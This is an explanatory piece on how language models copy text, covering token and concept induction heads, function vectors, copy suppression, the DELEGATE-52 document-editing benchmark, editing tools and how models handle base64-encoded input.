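Feucht and colleagues measured each head's attention to the last token of an upcoming word and to the next token of a random sequence. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because heads often attend to an unimportant token, such as the one that marks the start of the text. In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and concept copying scores correlated with attention to the last token of a word (0.44). When the model was about to copy "windowpane",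 which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the top token-copying heads attended to "window" and the top concept-copying heads attended to "ane".

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19 percent of the variation between heads, and 0.63 for about 40 percent, so where a head attends is a rough guide to what it copies. The third-best token head in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues observed may have been one of these.

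### Removing one kind of head

To find out which tasks need which heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists of ten words. A second list followed, with the first nine words translated into English and the tenth missing. Other prompts asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitals or an exact copy of the English words. In a "nonsense" version, the items to copy were random tokens. The researchers then ablated more and more of the highest-ranked heads of one kind, replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

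| Task | Without the top concept heads | Without the top token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | Accuracy falls sharply | Largely unaffected |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Largely unaffected |
| Copying nonsense | Largely unaffected | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Putting words in capitals | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

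Difficulty alone cannot explain why translation suffered when the concept heads were removed, because removing the token heads spared translation and destroyed nonsense copying. Llama-2-7b apparently has two routes from an earlier word to the output. It needs the concept heads to write *chat* for "cat" and the token heads to copy a meaningless string, but it can produce "cat" or "CAT" by either route.

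The two routes are less separate in the other models. Llama-3-8b seems to use both kinds of head for capitals. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest the two routes may not yet be fully separate in a model trained on so little text.

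The separation is also weaker for single-token words. Removing concept heads did less damage to the translation of these words from French, perhaps because token heads helped. The next token is also the end of the word, so both kinds of head would read from the same position.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) adds some observational support from novels. In some cases where attention heads correctly chose which earlier occurrence of a token to copy from, the tokens before the two occurrences usually did not match at all. In those cases, a rule that compares only preceding tokens could not have made the choice. The paper describes its findings as consistent with the two routes, but they only describe what heads do and don't establish what the model needs.

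### Paraphrasing instead of copying

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b still repeated a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, but changed the wording. It dropped "not without pleasure", turned "in many cases" into "many times" and moved a phrase forward. When Llama-3-8b, also without 32 token heads, had to copy a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, it wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

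Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a stroke or brain injury. Psychologists distinguish two routes for reading aloud. One converts letters into sounds, and the other recognises a known word as a whole and reaches its pronunciation through its meaning. In deep dyslexia, the first route is damaged. One patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school", so he still understood the words but could not convert their letters into sounds. People with the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, can read only by sounding words out. A model without concept heads is roughly like them, because it can reproduce a word exactly but struggles to translate it.

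The paraphrases are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues do not report how often paraphrasing occurs. They chose 32 heads because this number changed the wording without stopping the models from copying altogether. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b rewrote the loop correctly. Llama-2-7b produced a similar-looking line that does something else, and Pythia's version of the sentence lost most of the original content.

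The ability to copy English words also looks less robust when a model has to write a whole list. Without 32 token heads, Llama-3-8b copied a list of ten words but left out the numbers, and Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that contained some of the words. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia copied none of them. In the ablation tests, the prompt already supplied nine of the ten answers, and the researchers scored only the first token of the tenth. Concept heads may therefore be enough to fill a gap in a list but not to keep track of the whole list.

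### Changing the word without changing the language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should be usable in another language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with a method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt contains five translated words as examples, followed by a word for the model to translate. The model might have to translate "book" from German into Italian in one prompt and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another.

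Dumas and colleagues first took the entire hidden state at the last position of the German–Italian prompt and inserted it at the same layer of the French–Chinese prompt. In Llama 2 7B, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the insertion | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "Book" in Italian |

Inserting a state from the middle layers changed the output language but not the word being translated. The last position must therefore receive the language before the word.

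In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average where the model had read "lemon". The model translated the averaged states better than states from a single prompt. If it represented the word separately for each language, the average should have been a useless mixture. They found similar results in six other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

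Feucht and colleagues took only the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that asked for the Spanish *niño* ("child") in Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted outputs had changed the word but not the output language. The effect was strongest with the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating about that many heads also best separated translation from nonsense copying. Similar experiments worked in Llama-3-8b and with other combinations of languages, though not equally well.

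The choice of output language depends more on another group, the function vector heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7b still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. This did not work for every pair of prompts. Moving the outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt to the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model produce Italian. Function vector heads worked best from French–English to German–Russian, where concept heads worked least well, so the roles of the two groups are clearest when one combines results from different language pairs. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar division for whole sentences, with mostly separate heads for the target language and the meaning.

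The two groups overlap somewhat. In both Llama models, the best concept head is also the best function vector head by a large margin. Removing function vector heads also damages translation, since translation requires identifying both the word to translate and the target language. Ablation alone would make the groups look alike, and only the patching experiments distinguish them.

### How function vectors set the task

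Todd and colleagues made a model perform a task without examples by inserting the function vector, which is a sum of attention head outputs. In GPT-J, the heads that produce these outputs attend mainly to the answers in a few-shot prompt. In "dog : chien, bird : oiseau, cat :", those answers are *chien* and *oiseau*, which show that the next answer should be in French but don't contain the word *chat*.

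A function vector does not itself turn one word into another. Antonyms provide a simple argument for this. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to the representation of any word gave its opposite. Then

possible + v = impossible
impossible + v = possible

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and have no effect. But inserting a function vector does make models produce antonyms, so the vector must trigger further computation. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that the effect dropped sharply when they inserted the vector in late layers, where little computation remains.

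The vector also works outside the format of the examples. When prompted with 'The word "X" means', GPT-J gave X's antonym 1.5 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 percent of the time with it. These figures include only words for which the model had produced the right antonym after ten examples. The English–French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of a sentence along with the intended word.

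### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with ordinary induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads on repeated random tokens, so their results for these heads concern the token route. In seven models, the top 2 percent of heads by function vector score and the top 2 percent by induction score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But a typical function vector head scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of all heads in its model.

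This correlation can make an ablation misleading, because removing the top induction heads may also remove some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations of each kind of head while sparing the top 2 percent of the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

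Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion partly because they used a different measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt also tested this measure and found that, in models with at least 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Both results make sense if induction heads mainly help with text that repeats itself, since few-shot tasks usually require an answer that has not appeared before. Yin and Steinhardt did not test concept heads separately, so their experiment does not show how much these heads contribute to few-shot learning.

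### Separating meaning from spelling

The weights of the two kinds of head can also help researchers find out what a hidden state contains. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, multiplied each head's output matrix O by its value matrix V and added up the products for the top 80 concept heads of Llama-2-7b:

L = Σ OₕVₕ

Multiplying a hidden state by L should keep the information that concept heads would copy. The researchers call this a concept lens and built a token lens in the same way from the top 80 token heads.

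They tested the lenses with word analogies. From the states for "Athens", "Greece" and "China", they computed

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether the nearest result among all the words in the task was L·Beijing. With the concept lens, this kind of arithmetic was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for unchanged hidden states. On capital cities it matched the model's own accuracy after five examples. The token lens worked better for changes in spelling, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token lens. This fits the difference between the two cases, because the plural of "cow" changes what the word refers to, while "searches" mostly marks agreement with a subject.

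The relevant information takes up only part of the hidden state. A state in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 numbers, but reducing the lenses to their 256 strongest directions did not lower accuracy on the main tasks. The separation is incomplete. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens did better than a matrix built from all the model's heads. The arithmetic results also come from a single model, and the best layer varied with the task.

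The concept lens can also show how context changes a word's meaning. Llama-2-7b splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". Feucht and colleagues applied the lens to the state at "inals" and converted the result into likely tokens. Depending on the prompt, these related to sport, the Catholic Church or birds. The token was the same in every case, so the difference must have come from the surrounding text.

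### How word translation develops

*Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models learn to copy tokens before they learn to copy meanings. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and tested it every 185 million training tokens. The training data contained no deliberately matched translations, although some occurred by chance. The tests covered 72 ordered pairs of languages, and each prompt included five translated words as examples.

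By 9.5 billion training tokens, the model could repeat a word in the same language with 94.1 percent accuracy. When it had to translate, it often copied a word from the prompt instead, and at the peak these errors made up 56.3 percent of its answers. At first it mostly copied words from the examples, and later the word it was supposed to translate, which at least shows that it was attending to the right place. Correct translations that shared no tokens with the original word first appeared at about 11 billion training tokens.

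Tokens that two languages share sometimes help the model and sometimes mislead it. The Spanish *incorrectamente* is also a correct answer in Portuguese, so copying it works. But when translating the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French, the model copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as *irréparable*, which has a different meaning. Average accuracy was only 32.1 percent at the end of the run, and training had not yet converged.

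The ability to translate seems to develop before it shows in the model's answers. Körner and colleagues combined the first and last layers of the final model with middle layers from earlier in training. The combined model reached 90 percent of the final model's accuracy with middle layers from about halfway through training. Those layers could already do most of their part of the translation, but the layers around them had not yet learned to use it. The researchers connect these results with token and concept heads, but their experiments identify only groups of layers, not individual concept heads.

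Individual heads may change roles during training. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training, though Feucht and colleagues saw this less clearly in Pythia. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads in Pythia models began as induction heads, and never saw the reverse. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help models develop the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, some heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall as they develop other functions.

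Although models usually learn verbatim copying first, they may not need to. The stricter HAPAX model of Şahin and colleagues was far worse at copying than the ordinary model, but translated words more accurately on seven of eight translation tasks. Şahin and colleagues attribute this to their rule for selecting which tokens counted in training. The rule excluded many similar tokens within a language but usually kept matches across languages, so a larger share of the training signal came from words in different languages.

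## Rewriting a document with changes

When a user asks a model to correct one date in a contract, nearly all of the output should be identical to the original. The model has to copy the text, make changes where the instruction requires them, and resume copying at the right place. It can fail by missing a change or by making one the user didn't ask for.

Renaming a variable in four lines of code shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose the instruction is to rename "total" to "cost", and each word, number and symbol is one token. (Real tokenizers also encode spaces and line breaks.) The tokens in bold differ from the source:

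| Source | Output | Tokens copied | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| total = 0 | **cost** = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| for price in prices: | for price in prices: | 5 | 0 |
| total = total + price | **cost** = **cost** + price | 3 | 2 |
| print(total) | print(**cost**) | 3 | 1 |

The share of correct tokens is a poor measure of how well a model edits. A model that repeated the code unchanged would still get 13 of the 17 tokens right, and in a 5,000-token file with the same four changes, it would get 99.9 percent right.

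Matching earlier tokens, as induction heads do, gives the wrong answer at several points. After "print(", the source continues with "total", which the model must not copy. After the first "cost" it must write "=", but in the source "=" follows "total", and the prompt contains "cost" only in the instruction. After "cost =" in the third line, the closest match is the first line of the model's own output, which continues with "0". The model needs to keep its place in the source when the tokens no longer match. It also has to work out which uses of "total" the instruction covers. If the last line printed the words "total due" as a message, the model should leave them unchanged.

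### Heads that suppress or advance a token

Some attention heads lower the probability of a repeated token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses one in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a token that occurs earlier in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and reduces the token's logit. This mechanism, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

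This could help with the rename. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after "print(" the earlier layers give "total" a logit of 5 and "cost" a logit of 4. If these were the only candidates, "total" would have a probability of 0.73. A head that subtracts 2 from the logit of "total" reduces this to 0.27, and the model writes "cost".

In ordinary text, the suppressing head corrects for the model's tendency to copy too readily, which brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that makes ablation hard to interpret. If a researcher removes an overconfident copying head, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. On one narrow task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of this self-repair to copy suppression.

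Models seem to learn to copy before they learn to suppress copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines prompts like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, where the repeated name is the wrong answer. At one stage of training, the models do worse than chance because they favour the repeated name, but they recover later. In each of the fully trained 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers identified the head that most helped the model favour the correct name by suppressing the repeated one. From the last position, these three heads gave the second occurrence of the repeated name 93, 34 and 53 percent of their attention on average, and their outputs lowered that name's logit.

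Successor heads replace a token with the next one in an ordered series. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and do the same for months and numbers. A model would need this operation to renumber a list after inserting an item, for example by changing a later "3" to "4". The heads do not appear to store each pair separately. In models of different sizes and architectures, the paper found "mod 10" features behind the increments, each shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23. The same heads also perform unrelated tasks, so a head's role in one prompt may not be its role in another.

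These findings explain single departures from copying, mostly on prompts where the model supplies one word. No published work seems to describe a full circuit for editing a document. Such an account would have to show how the instruction determines which tokens to change, and how the model then resumes copying at the right place in the source.

### Testing edits by reversing them

More is known about how well models edit. In April 2026, Laban and other researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, sheet music and Python code. Each of its 310 "work environments" contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks, and some distractor files that are related to the document but irrelevant to the tasks.

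Judging an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with an instruction that reverses it. IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* gives the example of moving a piece of music from G major up to C major and then back down. In another case, described in IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them again. If s is the original document, M the model, and x→ and x← the two instructions, a round trip consists of

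t = M(s; x→)
ŝ = M(t; x←)

and the score is the similarity between s and ŝ, from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and started a new session for each edit. The model therefore never saw the original again and had to work from whatever the previous edit had left.

For each kind of document, a separate program breaks the text into meaningful parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares them. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes because comparing characters penalises harmless formatting differences, and a language model acting as judge tends to overlook small but serious errors. On reconstructions of roughly the right length, the best judge, GPT 5.4, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores.

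A model can get a perfect score with this method by returning the document unchanged both times. The researchers used GPT 5.4 to classify 12,409 individual edits, and by its classification the models had carried out 93.8 percent of them at least in part. However, 16.7 percent were only partial attempts, which are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high. A round trip also cannot show which of its two edits caused an error.

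### How much the documents changed

The best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 percent after one round trip and 80.9 percent after ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 lost an average of 25 percent. IBM reports that all 19 models lost an average of 18 percent after one round trip, a third after three and more than half after ten.

The researchers also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running Python code. In a separate test, they removed the distractor files. These are the scores in percent:

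| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 | After 10, with tools | After 10, without distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

Tools made all four models slightly worse. Distractors made little difference after one round trip but lowered scores by 3 to 8 points after ten, so a short test would have underestimated their effect.

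The effect of document length also grew over repeated round trips. The researchers prepared versions of different lengths for five kinds of document that are lists of entries, such as calendars and playlists. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 percent on those of about 10,000. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9 percent.

Python was the main exception. According to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, strong models lost less than 1 percent of a Python file on average over the whole series. They lost more of documents written mostly in ordinary prose. The researchers also found that GPT 5.2 kept slightly more of the content of documents with many repeated five-word sequences. This is surprising, because near-repeats make it harder to keep one's place when copying. The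 regular structure of such documents may help more than the repetition hurts, or models may have had more practice with code and tables.

Much of the loss probably comes from something other than copying. Splitting and merging files, or sorting entries into categories, was harder than making local changes to a string, although these correlations were weak. The average score after one round trip was 94.0 percent for tasks with a single type of operation, compared with 82.6 percent for tasks that combined five. To split a ledger by expense, a model has to decide where each entry belongs and write the entries in a new order. Misfiling an entry lowers the score even if every token in the entry is correct.

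### Why the losses slow down

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost the same share of what remained in every round trip, it would have finished with

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or 72 percent of the document. It actually kept 80.9 percent. After the first round trip, which cost 3.2 percent, the other nine cost about 2.0 percent each.

One reason is that each work environment has only five to ten editing tasks, so a series of ten round trips usually repeats some of them. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 performed the same edit and its reversal ten times. Its score fell from 94.0 to 87.1 percent, compared with 94.7 to 66.9 percent when the tasks varied. Repeating an edit does less new damage, perhaps because the model has already made the changes it tends to make. For example, if it converts all dates to one format the first time, it has none left to convert the second time.

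Averaging can produce the same pattern even if no single document degrades more slowly over time. Suppose three quarters of the documents lose nothing, and the remaining quarter lose 12.8 percent in every round trip. The average after one round trip is then 96.8 percent, as observed. After ten it is

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.872¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

or 81 percent, close to the actual result. The real differences between documents are less extreme, but they are large, as the results for Python show. The published averages do not reveal how much each explanation contributes.

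Documents can keep degrading even after the losses slow. When the researchers repeated the same edits to extend the series to 50 round trips, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 percent after 10 to 58.7 percent after 50.

### Small slips and large failures

A different calculation gives the chance that a copy contains no error at all. If a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong, independently of the others, the probability of copying 5,000 tokens perfectly is

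(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61

If a model copies each token correctly 99.99 percent of the time, about four in ten copies of a 5,000-token document will contain an error. After 20 successive copies, the chance that the document is intact is about 1 in 22,000, although only about 0.2 percent of its tokens will have changed. The chance of an intact document may matter more for a poem or a contract, and the share of changed tokens may matter more for a rough summary.

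Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large failures. Slips of this kind do not explain that pattern, because they would spread the damage fairly evenly over the round trips. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the total loss, depending on the model. Within ten round trips, such a failure occurred in 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55 percent of GPT 5.4's. Better models mostly had fewer large failures and had them later, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

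The researchers also separated missing content from altered content. If a document had n entries and the model returned m, deletion was the missing share, 1 − m/n, and corruption was the rest of the loss. For example, if a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 70 percent, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 20. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss in the weakest models but only 22 to 27 percent in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Stronger models' errors are therefore harder to notice, since a shorter document attracts attention but a wrong amount in a complete ledger may not. Some altered wording may resemble the paraphrases that Llama-2-7b wrote without its token heads, but nobody appears to have traced these errors to particular heads.

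### Objections to the test

Critics blamed the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, argued that an agent can reduce or increase the damage, depending on how good it is. The researchers had used a basic ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Criveti also blamed the length of the input, since tool use made the models read two to five times as many tokens and many models start to perform worse at around 10,000. The article recommends dividing a document into smaller pieces and letting the model work only on the relevant ones. IBM sells software for building such agents, but the researchers had also acknowledged that their harness was not state of the art.

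In its reply, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human supervision and agrees that the test's simple harness does not represent commercial systems, which can check intermediate results and use tools made for particular file types. Laban told IT Brew that the measured errors do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction. Microsoft still maintains that good results on short tasks do not guarantee reliable work over a long series of edits.

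A more specific objection is that the harness had no command for replacing a single passage. It let a model read, overwrite or delete a file, or run Python code. A model that changed one line by overwriting the file had to reproduce the rest, just as it would without tools, although it could have written a Python program to replace only that line. The experiment shows that access to tools is not enough, but it is weak evidence about tools made for local edits.

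The scores also leave out newer models, which may well do better. The 19 models tested date from November 2024 to March 2026, and over those 16 months the final score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT 5.4.

### Changing only the affected lines

Programming assistants usually avoid rewriting the whole file. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, notes that Claude's editing tool uses search and replace. The model writes the old passage and the new one, and an ordinary program replaces the first with the second. OpenAI's Codex instead writes a patch, a compact description of the lines to remove and add, and another program applies it.

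This greatly reduces copying. Suppose the old and new passages contain 30 tokens each. At the same error rate of one in 10,000, the model writes all 60 tokens correctly 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a copy of the 5,000-token file. A mistake in the old passage usually does no damage, because the program finds no match and rejects the edit. The old passage must also be unique in the file. In the code above, "total" occurs four times, so the model has to include enough of the surrounding line to identify one occurrence. Replacing every match would also turn "subtotal" into "subcost", unless the program matches whole words only.

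The programmer antirez explains why models still have to identify the old text in some way. If an edit specifies only a line number, such as line 22, it will damage the file when the user has since added a line above or the model is wrong about what line 22 contains. Retyping the old text guards against both problems, but it uses extra tokens and can fail on unusual characters or spaces. He therefore designed a tool that identifies the old text by a tag, so the program can still check the text without the model repeating it.

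Newer models can be worse than older ones at using unfamiliar tools. In July 2026, Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 misused a third-party editing tool that older Claude models had used correctly. One theory is that Anthropic trained the newer models so heavily on its own editing tool that they apply its conventions to other tools.

Complete systems also still fail on some simple tasks. In September 2026, *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tested three of them on office document tasks, including 50 classed as easy. On each of the first three, Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check of the finished file, while the other two systems passed. On several other tasks, the Chinese assistant Doubao scored 10 while the other two scored 100.

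### Changes that require other changes

A local edit leaves the rest of the document unchanged, which is a problem when other passages need to change too. If an author corrects a study's sample size from 2,000 to 20, a later sentence about "our large sample" becomes false, and a search for "2,000" will not find it. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models make these follow-on changes in scientific manuscripts. Five systems scored between 0.148 and 0.705 out of 1 on dependencies that were only implied or freely worded, so the best one missed about 30 percent. Language models still did better overall than programs that only substitute strings.

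*LEDGER* (2026) describes a system designed to make local edits while accounting for their effects on the rest of the document. It represents a document as a graph of parts that depend on one another and retrieves the parts relevant to each edit. The tests include series of three to five edits in which, for example, the model adds a definition to one section, uses it in a second and refers to both in a third. The system is meant to keep the computation per edit constant, whereas regenerating the whole document takes more computation as the document gets longer.

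### Using the source as a first draft

When a model does rewrite a whole document, a program can speed it up by guessing that the output will repeat the input. A model normally runs once for each token it writes, but a single run can check many proposed tokens. The program proposes the next stretch of the source, keeps it up to the first token that differs from the model's choice, and inserts the model's choice there. It then continues from the corresponding place in the source. If the program accepts only tokens that the model would have chosen, the output is the same as it would be without the speedup.

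In the renaming example, the runs would go as follows:

| Run | Accepted from the source | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | cost |
| 2 | = 0 for price in prices : | cost |
| 3 | = | cost |
| 4 | + price print ( | cost |
| 5 | ) | end of text |

The model runs five times instead of 18. The reduction would be far greater for a longer file with the same four changes, and it would be limited mainly by how many tokens the program proposes at a time.

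The method is less efficient when an edit adds or removes words, because the proposal no longer lines up with the output. Correct tokens after the first error are useless, since the model accepts only an unbroken run from the start. *DEdit* (2026) addresses this problem by revising the proposal before the model checks it, and it works on proposals in general, not just those taken from a source text. In one programming task, the first proposal would have yielded 8 usable tokens, although several later ones were correct. Two rounds of revision raised this to 18 and then 30, out of 31 proposed.

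## Decoding base64

When a model decodes "VGhlIGNhdCBzbGVlcHMu", the base64 form of "The cat sleeps.", none of the output words appear in the prompt, whereas most of them do when it copies or edits a document. An induction head that copied tokens from this string would only produce more base64. However, the decoding rule is short and exact, and an ordinary program can apply it in a few lines of code.

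### From three bytes to four characters

Base64 lets data of any kind pass through channels that accept only text. It treats the data as a row of bits, cuts the row into pieces of six, and writes each piece as one of 64 characters. The capitals A to Z stand for the values 0 to 25, the small letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and "+" and "/" for 62 and 63. Computers usually store an English letter in eight bits, or one byte. Three letters therefore take up 24 bits, which make exactly four pieces of six. This is how "Man" becomes "TWFu":

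| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | M, a, n |
| Byte values | 77, 97, 110 |
| In bits | 01001101 01100001 01101110 |
| The same bits in sixes | 010011 010110 000101 101110 |
| Values | 19, 22, 5, 46 |
| Characters | T, W, F, u |

To decode, a program runs the steps backwards. If the four characters have the values c₁ to c₄, the three bytes are

b₁ = 4c₁ + ⌊c₂ / 16⌋
b₂ = 16(c₂ mod 16) + ⌊c₃ / 4⌋
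b₃ = 64(c₃ mod 4) + c₄

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder of a division. For "TWFu" the first line gives 4 × 19 + 1 = 77, the code for M. If the text does not fill its last group of three bytes, the encoder adds zero bits and marks the gap with one or two equals signs.

Each letter depends on only two neighbouring characters, and a single wrong character damages at most two letters. A missing character does much more harm because it shifts every later bit six places earlier, so an ordinary decoder produces nonsense from there on.

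### Why the encoding is awkward for a language model

The same word looks different depending on where it starts. Base64 works in groups of three bytes, so what matters is the number of bytes before the word, divided by three, and in particular the remainder:

| Text | Base64 | Characters that hold parts of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | Y2F0 | Y, 2, F, 0 |
| (space) cat | IGNhdA== | G, N, h, d, A |
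| a cat | YSBjYXQ= | B, j, Y, X, Q |

In the second and third rows, the first and last characters also hold bits of the neighbouring text, so they change with it. The three middle characters are always "Nhd" in the second row and "jYX" in the third. In ordinary printable English text, "cat" has one possible spelling in the first position, 24 in the second and 32 in the third, or 57 in all. In "The cat sleeps." the word begins after four bytes, which puts it in the second position, and its spelling is "GNhdC".

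Tokenization adds a second difficulty, because a tokenizer may split the string in the middle of a group. Suppose it splits the start of our example into "VG", "hlI", "GNh" and "dCB". The groups are "VGhl", "IGNh" and "dCBz", so "hlI" contains the end of one group and the start of the next. To decode "GNh", the model has to take into account that five characters precede it, which makes "G" the second character of its group. At the start of a group, the same three characters would yield a control code and a byte that is not an English letter. In effect, a model that decodes by the rule has to add up the lengths of all the earlier tokens and take the remainder after division by four, or find some substitute for this count.

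The model must also know how each token is spelled, including which letters are capitals. In base64, "F" has the value 5 and "f" has the value 31, so changing "Y2F0" to "Y2f0" turns "cat" into "cg" followed by an invalid byte. Hiraoka and Inui's probes recovered the first letter of a token from its embedding much better than the later ones, but the later letters matter just as much for decoding base64.

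The encoding does leave some clues. For lowercase letters, the fourth character of each group depends only on the last letter, with *a* to *s* becoming "h" to "z" and *t* to *z* becoming "0" to "6". The first character is always "Y", "Z" or one of "a" to "e", and it leaves at most four candidates for the first letter. In "Y2F0", the "Y" limits the first letter to *a*, *b* or *c*, and the "0" means the last letter is *t*. Someone who knew only this could make a fair guess at "cat", particularly with the rest of the sentence to help.

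The clues that hold for lowercase English letters do not apply to text in other scripts. UTF-8, the usual character encoding, uses two bytes for "é" and three for a Chinese character. When the Chinese character for "cat" starts at a group boundary, it fills the whole group and becomes "54yr" in base64.

### What models can do with encoded text

In *LLMs Understand Base64*, published in March 2024, Florian Hartmann was surprised that chatbots could handle base64. He gave ChatGPT and Gemini the encoded form of "What is 2 + 3?" without telling them to decode it, and they answered correctly. "What is the capital of Finland?" also worked. But the models were inconsistent, and sometimes replied in base64, decoded the question without answering it, or did not respond at all. Hartmann guessed that training to be helpful had made it natural for them to follow an instruction in whatever form it arrived,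 as they do when a user writes in French.

These two examples are easy, however. Both questions begin with "What is", so their encodings begin with the same ten characters, "V2hhdCBpcy", which anyone who had seen them a few thousand times would recognise without knowing anything about bits.

Decoding explicit messages has since become routine. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models texts containing literal base64 strings. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87 messages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86. The scoring ignored case and all characters other than letters.

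It is harder for a model to do something with the content while that content stays encoded. Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o on nine sets of tasks, each with between 1,300 and 25,000 items. The instructions stayed in plain English, and the material to work on came either as plain text or in base64. These are the scores on seven of the nine. They are comparable along a row but not down a column, since the tasks are scored differently:

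| Task | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, base64 | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.2 | 95.9 | 91.7 | 72.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 37.4 |
| Summaries of conversations | 41.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 35.9 |
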